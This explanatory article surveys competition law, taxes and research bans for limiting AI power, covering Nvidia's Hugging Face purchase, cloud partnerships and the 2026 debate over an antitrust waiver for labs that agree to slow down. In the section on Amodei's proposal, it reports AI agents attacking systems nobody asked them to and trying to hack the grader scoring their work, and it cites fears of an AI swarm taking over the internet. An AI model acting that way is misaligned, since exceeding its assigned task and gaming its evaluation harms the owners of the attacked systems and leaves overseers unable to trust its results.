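# Policy tools for limiting AI power: competition law, taxes, and bans or limits on research into superintelligence, autonomous weapons and offensive cyber

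## What AI power is and which tools could limit it

AI power is the ability to shape markets, governments or conflicts by controlling advanced AI or the resources needed to build it. A small group of American companies holds much of that control. They design the chips, own the data centres and train the large language models that generate text for chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Governments also use these models, for office work and for war. Over the past few years, campaigners, economists, legislators and some of the AI companies have proposed ways to limit this power. Most of the proposals rely on competition law, taxes, or bans or strict limits on particular lines of research.

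People who want to limit AI power want to limit different things. Some worry about market power. In *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Corrigan (2025) warns that a few large technology companies control the computing, data, models and sales channels that every smaller AI firm needs, and so can decide which of those firms succeed.

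Others worry about coercion, the power of a government or a company to force people to do things. The AI Now Institute, a research and advocacy group, argued in 2025 that the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, DOGE, used AI to dismantle public services and centralise power under the pretext of efficiency. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank focused on advanced AI, raised the opposite concern in a submission to the White House. *Recommendations for the U.S. AI Action Plan* (Van Beek, 2025) warns that "rival authorities" equipped with AI could undermine the presidency.

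A different worry is what AI systems can do, whoever owns them. Van Beek asks for a moratorium on developing AI that could escape human control, including AI that can improve or copy itself. The most advanced form of such AI is usually called superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability across most cognitive tasks. If nobody can control such a system, it matters little how many companies built it.

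A tool that helps with one of these problems can make another worse. If a leading AI company were broken up, most of its capacity to build AI would survive elsewhere in the economy, as Corrigan points out, so market power would spread out but AI systems would remain roughly as capable. Two or three firms might then race each other, where one had previously led. Corrigan sees that competition as a benefit because it pushes firms to innovate, but it would be a drawback to someone who thinks AI is already improving too fast to control. The size of the effect is uncertain, since Corrigan also cites research in which innovation rises with competition up to a point and then falls, as thin profits leave firms less to spend on research.

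The opposite conflict is also possible. Van Beek wants the government to license large clusters of advanced chips continuously, with hardware that shuts itself down when an authorised server stops renewing the licence. This would be a strong check on dangerous systems, but it would also give whoever ran the licensing office considerable power to coerce others by turning off their computers.

### The AI supply chain and who controls it

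The AI supply chain runs from chips through cloud computing and models to the products people use. Cloud companies fill data centres with specialised chips and rent out the computing power. Developers use it to train models on very large amounts of data. These developers or other firms then turn the models into products, which they sell directly or through app stores, office software and phones.

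Nvidia dominates the chip layer. It reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, about double that of a year earlier, and $107.6 billion of it came from data centres. Net income was $65.3 billion, or 56% of revenue. The largest cloud firms accounted for $60.1 billion, more than half of the data-centre revenue, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's regulatory filing.

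Analysts compare chips of different makes by converting them into "H100-equivalents", the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same peak speed. By that measure, Nvidia supplied about 65.5% of the AI computing power that five big chip designers shipped in the last quarter of 2025, and Google about 22%, according to Voronoi's *Ranked*. *Data Insights*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, doubled its shipments of them between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents.

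In the cloud layer, ownership of AI computing power has become more concentrated, while spending has become slightly less so. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, Google alone holds around a quarter of the computing power that chip designers have sold since 2022, and about three quarters of Google's share comes from chips it designed itself. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) gives Amazon 26%, Microsoft 19% and Google 16% of a $168 billion quarterly market for cloud services, or 61% in all, compared with the roughly two thirds that Corrigan counted in early 2024. The two measures can differ because the spending figures include ordinary business computing as well as AI, and leave out the chips that a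 company such as Meta keeps for its own use.

The companies that train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, often rent their computing power from cloud companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates usage for the five developers with the most computing power at the end of 2025. OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1.0 million and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI developer, 0.6 million. These estimates have wide ranges, and DeepMind's figure could be anywhere from 1.0 to 2.5 million. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use.

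Together the five probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power, and OpenAI some 10% to 15%, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). These shares could rise quickly. If OpenAI and Anthropic started with 20% between them and grew a third faster each year than the world total, they would hold about 80% within five years. Both have the money to attempt such growth. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026 and had reportedly neared $45 billion by May. Epoch AI estimates that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter. OpenAI's president testified that his company would spend $50 billion on computing over the year.

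Firms that operate at several layers have leverage over those that do not. Google builds chips, runs a cloud, trains models and owns both the Android phone system and an app store, so it depends on few outsiders. OpenAI lacked that independence when ChatGPT became popular. In January 2023, as Corrigan recounts, it accepted $10 billion in cash and cloud credits from Microsoft. In return, Microsoft became its exclusive cloud provider, gained a licence to use its models, and was to take 75% of its profits until the investment had paid off and 49% after that. OpenAI has since signed cloud deals with Google and Amazon as well. Anthropic has agreed to rent an entire data centre from xAI, a direct rival that is now part of SpaceX, in a deal worth up to $15 billion a year, according to Epoch AI.

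These numbers are rough guides to market power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* warns that H100-equivalents reflect specifications on paper, and that most of its estimates could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. Nvidia's profit may come from a lack of rivals, a temporary shortage, or years of successful research, and its accounts alone don't show which. Revenue is an even poorer guide to coercion, since an army or a police force can do a great deal with a model it rents cheaply. A lead in the model layer also doesn't keep capabilities in few hands for long. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the best open-weight model, which anybody can download and run, was six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities.

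### How competition law, taxes and prohibitions work

Competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, has three main branches. The first, merger control, allows officials to examine a purchase, usually before it closes, and to block it or demand changes if it would substantially reduce competition. It exists for deals like Nvidia's agreement to buy Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and tools. The second branch allows firms to be large but forbids them from using a dominant position to shut rivals out, as a cloud company might if it refused computing power to developers that compete with its own models. The usual remedies are fines and orders to change conduct. A more drastic remedy is structural separation, which bars a firm from owning businesses at two layers of a supply chain or makes it sell one of them. The third branch covers agreements between rivals, especially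 agreements to fix prices, limit output or divide up customers. An agreement among AI companies to slow down together could violate these rules unless legislators grant an antitrust exemption.

Merger control has gaps that matter for AI. Van Beek cites a 2021 study by the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two American competition authorities, which found that five large technology companies had not reported 94 acquisitions above the size threshold for reporting. Some of these may have been lawfully exempt from reporting. Partnerships are even harder to classify. For example, Microsoft gained great influence over OpenAI in 2023 without buying it.

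A tax changes behaviour by changing a price. Suppose a government charges AI companies one dollar for every million tokens that their models process. (A token is a word or piece of a word, the unit in which language models handle text and in which sellers usually bill for it.) The companies will try to pass the dollar on, and some customers will respond by using less AI. Who ends up bearing the tax has little to do with who sends the money to the tax office. In a competitive market, the buyers' share of a small tax is roughly

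εₛ / (εₛ + ε_d)

where εₛ is the percentage by which sellers expand supply when the price rises by 1%, and ε_d is the percentage by which buyers cut back. If εₛ is 3 and ε_d is 1, buyers bear 75 cents of the dollar and sellers 25. The side that can more easily walk away pays less. In the short run the world has a fixed number of data centres, so their owners cannot walk away and would bear most of a new tax. Over several years they can build fewer, and more of the burden moves to users.

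Economic rent is profit above what was needed to bring an investment about, such as profit from market power. A tax that fell only on rent would in theory leave investment unchanged, because the investor would have gone ahead anyway. It would raise money and take wealth from the most powerful firms, but it would do little to slow the technology. A tax on tokens or chips would do more to slow it, but the more the tax discouraged AI use, the less revenue it would raise. In practice, rent is hard to tell apart from a fair reward for risk, as Nvidia's accounts show.

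A ban can apply to research, development, deployment or use. A ban on research forbids people to investigate a method or publish what they find. A ban on development allows the research but forbids anyone to build or train a particular kind of system. A ban on deployment allows a company to build the system but not to release or field it. A ban on use leaves the system available but forbids people to do certain things with it, and punishes those who do. Banning work at an earlier stage catches danger sooner but also blocks more harmless work. This drawback is especially serious for dual-use research, whose results serve both harmful and beneficial ends. The study of software weaknesses, for instance, helps both the people who repair them and the people who exploit them to break in.

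Legislators who want to regulate AI development need something they can measure before a system exists. They have often chosen training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The largest known training run on Epoch AI's list was for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5×10²⁶ operations, though developers disclose little and there may well have been larger runs. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, developers would reach a ceiling ten times the size of the Grok 4 run in about seventeen months. A ceiling on single runs would also miss much of what AI companies do with their chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its computing in 2025 roughly evenly between research and training and serving users. It also estimates that in 2024 most of the computing for research and training went to experiments rather than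 final training runs.

Some organisations propose several tools at once. In the Future of Life Institute's submission of March 2025, for example, Van Beek combines the moratorium on uncontrollable AI with stricter merger review, action against dominant firms, a ban on models capable of superhuman persuasion, mandatory off-switches and export controls on the most dangerous models. The summary of proposals includes no tax. In principle these tools can support each other, since a moratorium would limit what a larger number of competitors could race to build. But they can also conflict. Under the submission, competition authorities would guard against collusion by scrutinising agreements between AI developers and large technology firms, and companies that wanted to pause together might need similar agreements. Musk, who runs one of the five developers listed above, funded the institute's first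 research grants and was still an external adviser in 2025, which is relevant to its call for action against "Big Tech".

National governments would apply most of these tools. However, local campaigns led to a pause in data-centre construction in the Netherlands and Chile, according to the AI Now Institute. Limits on weapons would need agreement between states to have much effect. The table lists the main tools.

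| Tool | What it acts on | Who would apply it |
|---|---|---|
| Merger control | Purchases that join firms or layers of the supply chain | Competition authorities and courts |
| Rules on dominant firms, including structural separation | Conduct and ownership of the largest firms | Competition authorities and courts; legislatures for new separation rules |
| Rules on agreements, and exemptions from them | Cooperation between rival AI companies | Competition authorities and courts; legislatures for exemptions |
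| Taxes on tokens, chips or data centres | The amount of AI that people build and use | Legislatures and tax authorities |
| Taxes on profits, and public ownership stakes | The wealth that AI companies accumulate | Legislatures, tax authorities and public funds |
| Prohibition of superintelligence | The capability of AI systems | Legislatures, and states by treaty |
| Limits on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention | Means of coercion in war and policing | States by treaty; defence ministries |
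| Limits on offensive cyber research | The ability to find and exploit weaknesses in other people's computer systems | Legislatures and export-control offices; AI companies through their own access rules |

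## The case for using competition law to spread AI power

Most new AI products depend on models, cloud services and chips that a few firms control. The law professors Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, argue that such a firm can overcharge its customers, copy their products, favour its own business over theirs or refuse to serve them. They also see harms that don't show up in prices. When many organisations rely on one supplier, its failure can disrupt critical infrastructure. Profits go to a small group of executives and shareholders, whose wealth brings them political influence. And if a few models supply much of what people read, the owners of those models can steer public debate.

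The Open Markets Institute, an American group that campaigns against monopolies, puts more weight on democracy. *Stopping Big Tech from Becoming Big AI*, by its researchers von Thun and Hanley (2024), sets out a plan for using competition policy to keep AI "open for all". The institute's *Same Gatekeepers, New Gateway*, from November 2026, extends the argument to AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. A company whose agent picks the shop, the airline and the news source for millions of people would have power over all three industries. The group's allies also oppose an antitrust exemption for AI companies that wish to coordinate (Hanley and Rao, 2026, *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*).

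Support also comes from the political right. In her September 2025 speech *Winning the Race in Artificial Intelligence Through Real Competition*, Gail Slater, then the Trump administration's chief antitrust prosecutor, presented antitrust enforcement as a way to win the AI race. She argued that start-ups produce many of the breakthroughs and need protection from incumbents that would shut them out. She also worried that if thousands of products rest on the same few models, any bias in those models spreads to all those products, and users who dislike it have nowhere else to go.

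### Rules in advance or lawsuits afterwards

These advocates disagree about method. Except in merger control, officials enforcing competition law mostly wait for a company to break the law and then take it to court. Slater prefers this approach. She compared antitrust to a scalpel and regulation to a sledgehammer, because a lawsuit stops one company's misconduct while a rule written early can lock in the direction of a whole young industry. Large firms can also afford the cost of following rules more easily than small ones, which she said is why many monopolists lobby for regulation.

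Narechania and Sitaraman want to keep the lawsuits but doubt that they will be enough, because American courts have made several kinds of case hard to win. If a cloud company sells computing power below cost until its smaller rivals close, and then raises its prices, a plaintiff must prove both that the price was below cost and that the company was likely to earn back its losses later. A cloud company might also charge independent AI developers a high price for computing power while selling its own AI products cheaply. In 2009 the Supreme Court rejected a similar complaint against the telephone company AT&T, reasoning that AT&T had no duty to sell its rivals the wholesale service.

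A third route is the essential-facilities doctrine. It requires a monopolist to share something that competitors need and cannot feasibly copy or get elsewhere, if sharing it is practical. Cloud infrastructure might qualify. But the Supreme Court said in 2004 that it had never recognised the doctrine, and declined to adopt or reject it.

Enforcement after the event is also slow. In 2018 the European Commission, which enforces the EU's competition rules, fined Google over how it licensed its Android phone software. Europe's top court upheld the €4.1 billion fine only in July 2026, according to Law360's *EU Top Court Upholds €4.1B Google Android Fine*. ChatGPT was released, and a new industry grew up around it, before the case was settled. Private lawsuits may not make up for this delay, since a developer that rents computing power from a cloud company has good reason not to sue it.

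Slater's warning about premature rules is reasonable in a field that changes this fast. Narechania and Sitaraman answer that the models change quickly but the structure of the industry doesn't. They add that waiting is also risky because of the Collingridge dilemma, in which officials at first know too little about a technology to regulate it well, and by the time they know enough, its makers are too powerful to regulate.

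The article's claim of stability has held up better for cloud computing than for chips. The three cloud companies it named in 2024 still lead the market. It put Nvidia's share of graphics processors for AI at 80% to 95%. By the end of 2025, Google's own chips made up about a fifth of the computing power that the big designers shipped. Nvidia's share of that broader total was about two thirds, so a rule that covered only Nvidia would already miss about a third of it.

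Antitrust enforcement and regulation are also more alike than the scalpel and sledgehammer comparison suggests. Slater praised a court order that makes Google share data with its rivals for years. That order is a form of regulation, though a judge wrote it and it binds only one company.

### How each instrument would work on AI

In an American merger review, firms planning a large deal must notify the authorities and wait, usually for 30 days. Officials can let the deal through or send a "second request", which demands many more documents and extends the wait. When the two firms work at different layers of the supply chain, officials ask whether the merged firm could damage rivals by cutting off or degrading something those rivals need, and whether it would profit from doing so.

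Tying means refusing to sell a product that buyers badly need unless they also take a second one. The plaintiff must show that the products are separate, that the seller has power over the first, and that the condition pushes buyers towards the second. Nvidia may face such a case. The Justice Department is investigating whether it offered larger allocations of its scarce chips to customers who also bought its networking equipment and processors based on technology from Groq, a chip start-up. The Chinese journalist 鲍 reports this in *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事*, citing Reuters, and notes that an investigation does not prove wrongdoing. If officials proved their case, the usual remedy would be an order to sell the chips without the condition.

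Jing (2026) argues in *Google Isn't Competing in AI on a Level Field* that Google collects training data through a form of tying. Publishers must let Google's software read their sites to appear in its search results. Since 2023 Google has offered them a setting meant to keep their work out of AI training without removing it from search, but Jing argues that appearing in search and supplying training data remain tied in practice. Rival AI developers have no search engine of comparable reach to offer in return, so they compete for the same material on worse terms. The disadvantage may be smaller than this suggests, because rivals have also copied large parts of the open web without paying.

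Self-preferencing is a looser idea, in which a firm favours its own products on a platform its competitors also depend on. Bologa (2026) reports in *AI Antitrust* that Slater, after leaving office, gave the example of a dominant cloud provider that offers its own AI products better prices or earlier access to computing power. Such conduct is often legal under American law because companies may generally choose whom to deal with.

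Structural separation would remove companies' motive to favour their own products. Narechania and Sitaraman cite a 1906 law that stopped American railways from carrying most goods in which they had a stake, so that they couldn't favour their own cargo. The modern equivalent would bar cloud companies from owning AI models. Google would have to give up either its cloud business or Gemini, and Amazon and Microsoft would have to give up their own models. Depending on the wording, they might also have to sell their stakes in Anthropic and OpenAI. The main advantage is that officials could easily check whether a cloud company owns a model business. The drawback is that companies would lose whatever they gained by designing the layers together. Because of this concern, Narechania and Sitaraman would let companies keep chips and clouds together for now.

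Even after separation, a cloud company could charge some developers more than others or turn them away. A duty to give access on equal terms would address this by requiring the company to serve all customers who meet its conditions and to publish its prices. Legislators could impose the duty alongside separation or in place of it.

A duty to treat all customers equally is much harder to enforce without separation. Suppose Google charged its own AI laboratory and Anthropic the same high price for computing. Anthropic would lose money, but Google would only move money between its own accounts. Equal prices therefore protect rivals only if somebody also checks that the prices are reasonable, which is why such duties have often come with price regulation. Equal quality is even harder to enforce, because a cloud company can give its own engineers the newest chips a few months early, or move their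 jobs to the front of the queue, and outsiders may never find out.

Interoperability rules make it easier for customers to switch suppliers. Telephone companies were once made to let customers keep their numbers when they changed provider, and competition increased because switching was easier. For AI, Narechania and Sitaraman suggest a common application programming interface, the set of commands through which one program uses another. A business could then move from an OpenAI model to a Google one without rewriting its software. Similar standards could help developers move between cloud providers. These rules interfere with ownership less than the other tools do, but they do little for a customer when only one supplier has enough chips.

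Narechania and Sitaraman disagree with people who think open models make all this unnecessary because anyone can download one and build on it. Open models still need chips and clouds to run on, and large firms have often turned open software to their own advantage. In 2019, for instance, Amazon launched a cloud database service based on MongoDB, a database that others had developed in the open. Control of the place where developers find open models would be another such advantage.

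### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

More than 18 million developers and 200,000 companies use Hugging Face, which hosts over 3 million models and 500,000 data sets, according to the Taiwanese journalist 方 (2026), in *輝達百億美元併購Hugging Face 美國司法部審查影響AI競爭*. On 3 September 2026, Nvidia announced that it would buy the company for $12.93 billion. Shareholders would receive $11.9 billion, and up to $1 billion would be used to retain staff. Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027.

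The Justice Department is asking whether Nvidia's Hugging Face deal would let the company "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use it to hurt rivals, according to Stan (2026) in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*. By 29 October officials had not publicly issued a second request, which suggests they were still gathering information. A wider investigation of Nvidia, which began under President Biden, is also under way. In July, France's competition authority had almost completed its own long-running case against the company, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *France's antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says*.

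If Nvidia owned Hugging Face, it could harm rivals by making models easiest to find and run when they suit its own chips, delaying support for competing chips, or studying which developers were moving to them. It would have a financial motive to do so. Hugging Face has annual revenue of about $150 million, while Nvidia's data-centre business brought in $107.6 billion in a single quarter. A rise of less than 0.04% in Nvidia's yearly sales would make up for losing all of Hugging Face's revenue. The price also suggests this motive, because paying about 86 times annual revenue makes sense only if Nvidia expects very fast growth or values the platform for what it does for the rest of the business.

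Nvidia's ability to do harm is less certain. Open models are files that people can copy, so developers who felt cheated could host them elsewhere. Driving them away would also waste most of the $12.93 billion. Nvidia has promised to keep Hugging Face open and to support other companies' chips and clouds, and says the platform will be a counterweight to closed systems such as OpenAI's. The Justice Department could make that promise a binding condition. Officials would then have to monitor compliance for years, with all the problems of equal-access duties, whereas blocking the deal would require no monitoring.

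European officials must first settle whether they have the power to review the purchase. Under the EU's usual test, at least two of the firms in a merger must each have more than €250 million of annual sales in the EU. Hugging Face would fall short of that even if all its customers were European. The test uses sales because they are easy to measure and are usually a reasonable guide to a company's importance, but they are a much poorer guide for a platform that gives most of its services away. Germany and Austria have added tests based on the purchase price for this reason, and American notification rules are also based mainly on the size of the deal.

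Ten civil society organisations have asked European authorities to investigate anyway. They fear Europe would swap dependence on other people's models for dependence on Nvidia's chips, according to Bologa.

A court case about an earlier purchase could affect their chances. In 2024 Nvidia agreed to buy Run:ai, an Israeli start-up whose software helps customers get more work out of their AI chips. Run:ai's sales were also below the EU threshold, but Italy used a national power to examine the deal and passed it to the Commission. The Commission approved the purchase, but Nvidia still went to court to dispute the Commission's right to review it. As of 5 December 2026, the EU court's judgment was due on 16 December. If Nvidia wins, the Commission will find it harder to use referrals from national authorities to review purchases of small but important companies. Countries with price-based tests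 could probably still act themselves.

Another ruling may help the Commission if it gets to review the deal. Booking, which dominates online hotel reservations in Europe, had tried to buy eTraveli, a flight agency with which it barely competes. In September 2026 the EU's General Court upheld the Commission's decision to block the purchase, because even a tiny increase in market share can do harm if it helps keep a dominant position in place. Schrepel (2026), in *Keeping a market where it is can now be the harm*, warns that the reasoning applies narrowly and that Booking can still appeal. Even so, Nvidia and Hugging Face also sell different things, and the worry about their deal is likewise that it would protect an existing position.

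### Partnerships and deals that stop short of a purchase

Large technology companies have gained influence over AI start-ups without buying them. In January 2025, Federal Trade Commission staff published a study of three such partnerships: Microsoft's with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. The cloud companies received shares of revenue or profit and, in some cases, rights to be consulted or to limit the start-ups' dealings with others. The start-ups had to spend much of the money they received on their partners' cloud services. The partners exchanged confidential technical and business information.

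The staff warned that the partnerships might leave other developers short of computing power and skilled people, make it expensive for the start-ups to change clouds, and give the cloud companies knowledge that their rivals lacked. They did not accuse anyone of breaking the law. The second worry has since eased, because OpenAI and Anthropic now each rent computing power from several companies. Start-ups that can raise tens of billions of dollars were evidently less locked in than they looked, but smaller ones have less room to bargain.

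In a second kind of deal, the buyer licenses a start-up's technology and hires its leading staff without buying the company. Merger rules apply to purchases of shares or assets, and in the United States a non-exclusive licence usually counts as neither. The start-up still exists but may no longer be much of a competitor. In the largest example so far, Nvidia paid $20 billion to license Groq's technology and hired its top executives. According to Stan, the Justice Department is examining whether Nvidia structured the deal this way to avoid a merger review.

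Competition authorities can sometimes treat a deal as a merger even if it isn't structured as one. When Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, an AI start-up, in 2024 and licensed its models, the British competition authority decided that the arrangement counted as a merger. It then cleared the deal because Inflection had been too weak a competitor for its loss to matter much. American law could take the same approach if legislators required companies to report these deals. But ordinary hiring would become riskier, because engineers often change jobs and someone would have to decide how many hires amount to a merger.

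### Google search and the European platform cases

The Google search case is the fullest test so far of what lawsuits can do about AI. A federal judge found in 2024 that Google had illegally monopolised search. In September 2025 he ordered it to share important search data with qualified competitors and supply them with search results. Those competitors can include AI companies, as Slater stressed in her speech that month. A chatbot needs a good search index to answer questions about current events, and Google had built the best one partly with data from users it had won illegally. The judge also said Google could not use the same methods to dominate generative AI.

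He did not break Google up, and neither did the judge in a second case, about its advertising technology. Hendrix (2026), in *AI Hype Helped Google Dodge an Antitrust Breakup. What Comes Next?*, attributes this partly to excitement about AI. In the search case, the judge had reasoned that AI companies were better placed to challenge Google than any ordinary search company had been in decades. Both sides appealed against his decision in early 2026. The case gives some support to each camp. AI rivals gained something valuable from a lawsuit, as Slater hoped, but the government had filed it in 2020, and Google stayed intact.

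European officials have gone further in applying the law to AI on dominant platforms. In December 2025 the European Commission opened an investigation into whether Meta was shutting rival chatbots out of WhatsApp while keeping its own assistant there. It opened another into whether Google used publishers' articles and YouTube videos for AI on terms that hurt both the publishers and competing developers, which is close to Jing's complaint. Both investigations came after the conduct they examine. The Commission decides the cases itself, though the companies can challenge its decisions in court.

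The EU also has the Digital Markets Act, which sets standing rules in advance for the largest platforms. In January 2026 the Commission began to spell out what the act requires of Google. One set of proceedings concerned giving rival AI services the same access to Android's features that Gemini has. Another concerned access to Google's search data, including whether chatbot providers qualify for it. Europe has thus begun to try what Narechania and Sitaraman propose, but only for platforms at the end of the supply chain, and it has not separated cloud providers from model developers.

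### What market power in AI could cost

All these tools rest on the assumption that market power in AI does harm. Athey and Scott Morton (2025) examine that assumption with a mathematical model in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*. In the model, a small economy buys its AI from a foreign monopolist, and only one part of the economy can use it. The monopolist charges each firm that adopts AI an access fee, φ, plus a usage fee on every unit the firm produces. Firms that adopt AI no longer need unskilled workers.

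In the model, the country's welfare with AI, divided by its welfare without AI, equals

(m₀ / m₁)^α × (F / (F + φ))^(α/(σ−1)) × (Y₁ / Y₀)

The first term compares the cost of producing one unit without AI (m₀) and with it (m₁), where α is the share of spending that goes to the sector that can use AI. The second term measures variety, where F is a firm's other fixed costs and σ measures how readily customers switch between products. When the access fee rises, fewer firms can survive, so customers have fewer products to choose from. The third term compares national income with AI (Y₁) and without it (Y₀), and falls as fees flow abroad.

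As an invented example, suppose that α is one half, σ is 3, AI halves the cost of production, and the access fee is as large as a firm's other fixed costs. The first term is then 1.41 and the second is 0.84, so their product is 1.19. The country is 19% better off if its income stays the same, but worse off than it would have been without AI if its income falls by more than about 16%.

The best-known result in Athey and Scott Morton's model is a "double harm" to workers whom AI displaces. When AI is cheap, these workers crowd into the rest of the economy and push wages down there. A higher AI price usually doesn't bring their old jobs back, because a firm that has automated won't reverse its decision over a modest price increase, and it makes the things they buy more expensive. Athey and Scott Morton also find that a monopolist whose usage fee is capped will raise its access fee, and vice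 versa, so equal-access rules have to control both.

The finding is theoretical, so it shows how market power could do harm but not how much harm it does. It fits countries without an AI industry best, because their fees go abroad, as in the model. Much of the profit from American AI stays in the United States, though it may reach few people there. The model also has a single supplier, while real customers can choose among several. Athey and Scott Morton themselves note that if monopoly profits are the main reward for building frontier AI, cutting them too far could weaken the incentive to build it.

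### Whether frontier AI is a natural monopoly

A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two or more. Local water pipes are the standard example, because a second network would double the cost without carrying more water. Jai Vipra and Anton Korinek argued in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) that the market for the most capable AI models tends toward natural monopoly, because training a model costs an enormous amount while serving one more customer costs little. If they are right, the industry's costs favor concentration, and any competition created by competition law wouldn't last.

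How much extra firms add to the total cost depends on how much of that cost is fixed. Suppose research and training cost $5 billion and serving all the customers costs another $5 billion. That even split is close to Epoch AI's estimate of how OpenAI divided its computing in 2025. One firm could do everything for $10 billion. Two firms that each trained a model would spend $15 billion between them, and five would spend $30 billion. If serving customers cost $50 billion instead, a second firm would add only 9% to the total. The case for a natural monopoly therefore weakens as use of AI grows and strengthens as training budgets grow.

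So far the industry doesn't look like a monopoly. Competition officials often measure concentration by adding up the squares of firms' percentage shares, which gives 10,000 when one firm has the whole market. For the computing power that the five largest American developers used at the end of 2025, the sum is about 2,200, roughly what four or five equal firms would produce. American merger guidelines treat anything above 1,800 as highly concentrated, so this is an oligopoly, but its firms compete actively. Anthropic more than tripled its annualised revenue in the first three months of 2026, which would have been very difficult if customers were tied to the market leader. Open-weight models are some months behind the leading models. The trade association CCIA, whose members include Google and Amazon, argues that a breakthrough by a chip start-up or an open model can upset a leading firm at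 any layer of the industry.

That evidence comes from a few years of strong rivalry during a boom, so it can't show that five developers will survive the next decade. Investors are funding several very expensive attempts to build much the same thing. In *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, Tom Wheeler (2026), a former head of the US communications regulator, uses the history of American railways to warn that a crash could let dominant firms absorb their weakened rivals. He wants officials to act before that happens. Training costs are also still rising, so each new generation of models could leave fewer firms able to compete.

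Even if they don't, the argument defeats only some of the tools. It counts heavily against splitting a leading developer into several, since each piece would have to pay for its own frontier model. It counts much less against separating clouds from models or requiring equal access. Vipra and Korinek wanted competition authorities to stop a model monopolist from extending its power into the products built on its model. Narechania had also described machine learning as having features of a natural monopoly before he and Sitaraman proposed regulating AI with the law that governs railways and telephone networks. Legislators first wrote those rules for monopolies that officials could not sensibly break up.

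## The dispute over letting rival AI companies agree to slow down

An AI company that slows down alone risks losing customers to rivals that don't. If all the leading developers slowed down at once, none would fall behind the others, but they would have to agree on it first. American antitrust law, which exists to keep rivals competing, may forbid such an agreement. Since September 2026, the companies, their customers and the US government have been arguing about whether AI safety deserves an exception.

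### Amodei's proposal and the replies

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked the industry to slow down for two reasons. First, he believes that recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build the next generation of AI, has sped up progress drastically since the summer. Second, in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the "grader" that evaluated their work. The damage was small, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

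Amodei saw little point in a pause in 2023 because models were too weak to show researchers how advanced AI might go wrong. He now thinks that an extra year or two of work on alignment, which means getting AI systems to act as their makers intend, could greatly reduce the risk. He wants companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and outsiders to confirm that they have, but he doesn't want companies to stop training models.

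Amodei's plan has three steps. First, evaluators from outside organisations would work inside each company with the same access as an employee, as some bank supervisors do in banks. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. The agreement between companies raises antitrust problems. Amodei acknowledged this and asked the government to mediate, or at least to issue a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*.

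Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all responded favourably the same day. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also agreed, but Nvidia's Jensen Huang had opposed slowing down two days earlier, according to Parekh (2026), in *'All Together Now' in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon's 'Blip 3.0'*. Altman went further than Amodei on the legal question, saying OpenAI didn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption before starting work.

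Critics asked why these men should set the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial racing makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it. The company was also preparing to go public and telling investors about a potential $30 trillion market. Amodei's concern may be sincere, but a company in the lead has less to lose from a slowdown than one trying to catch up.

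### What American law forbids rivals to agree

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, bans every contract or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains somebody's trade, so courts have read the law as banning only unreasonable restraints. They use two tests to decide whether a restraint is unreasonable.

Courts condemn some agreements outright, or "per se". If a plaintiff proves that competitors agreed to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output, the court won't consider their reasons, because such agreements almost always do harm. Courts assess most other agreements under the "rule of reason". The plaintiff must first show that the agreement harmed competition. The companies can then show that it also helped competition, for example by making a new product possible. The plaintiff can still win by showing that the companies could have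 achieved the same benefit in a less harmful way.

A coordinated pause might be the kind of agreement that courts condemn outright. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, argues that it is, in form, an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products. Amodei's version is milder because progress would continue, but an agreed limit on how fast products improve still limits competition. The US government brought such a case in 1969, when it accused the big American carmakers of agreeing to hold back the development of pollution controls. The carmakers settled. The case is also a warning about agreements to slow research, because the research they allegedly slowed would have protected the public.

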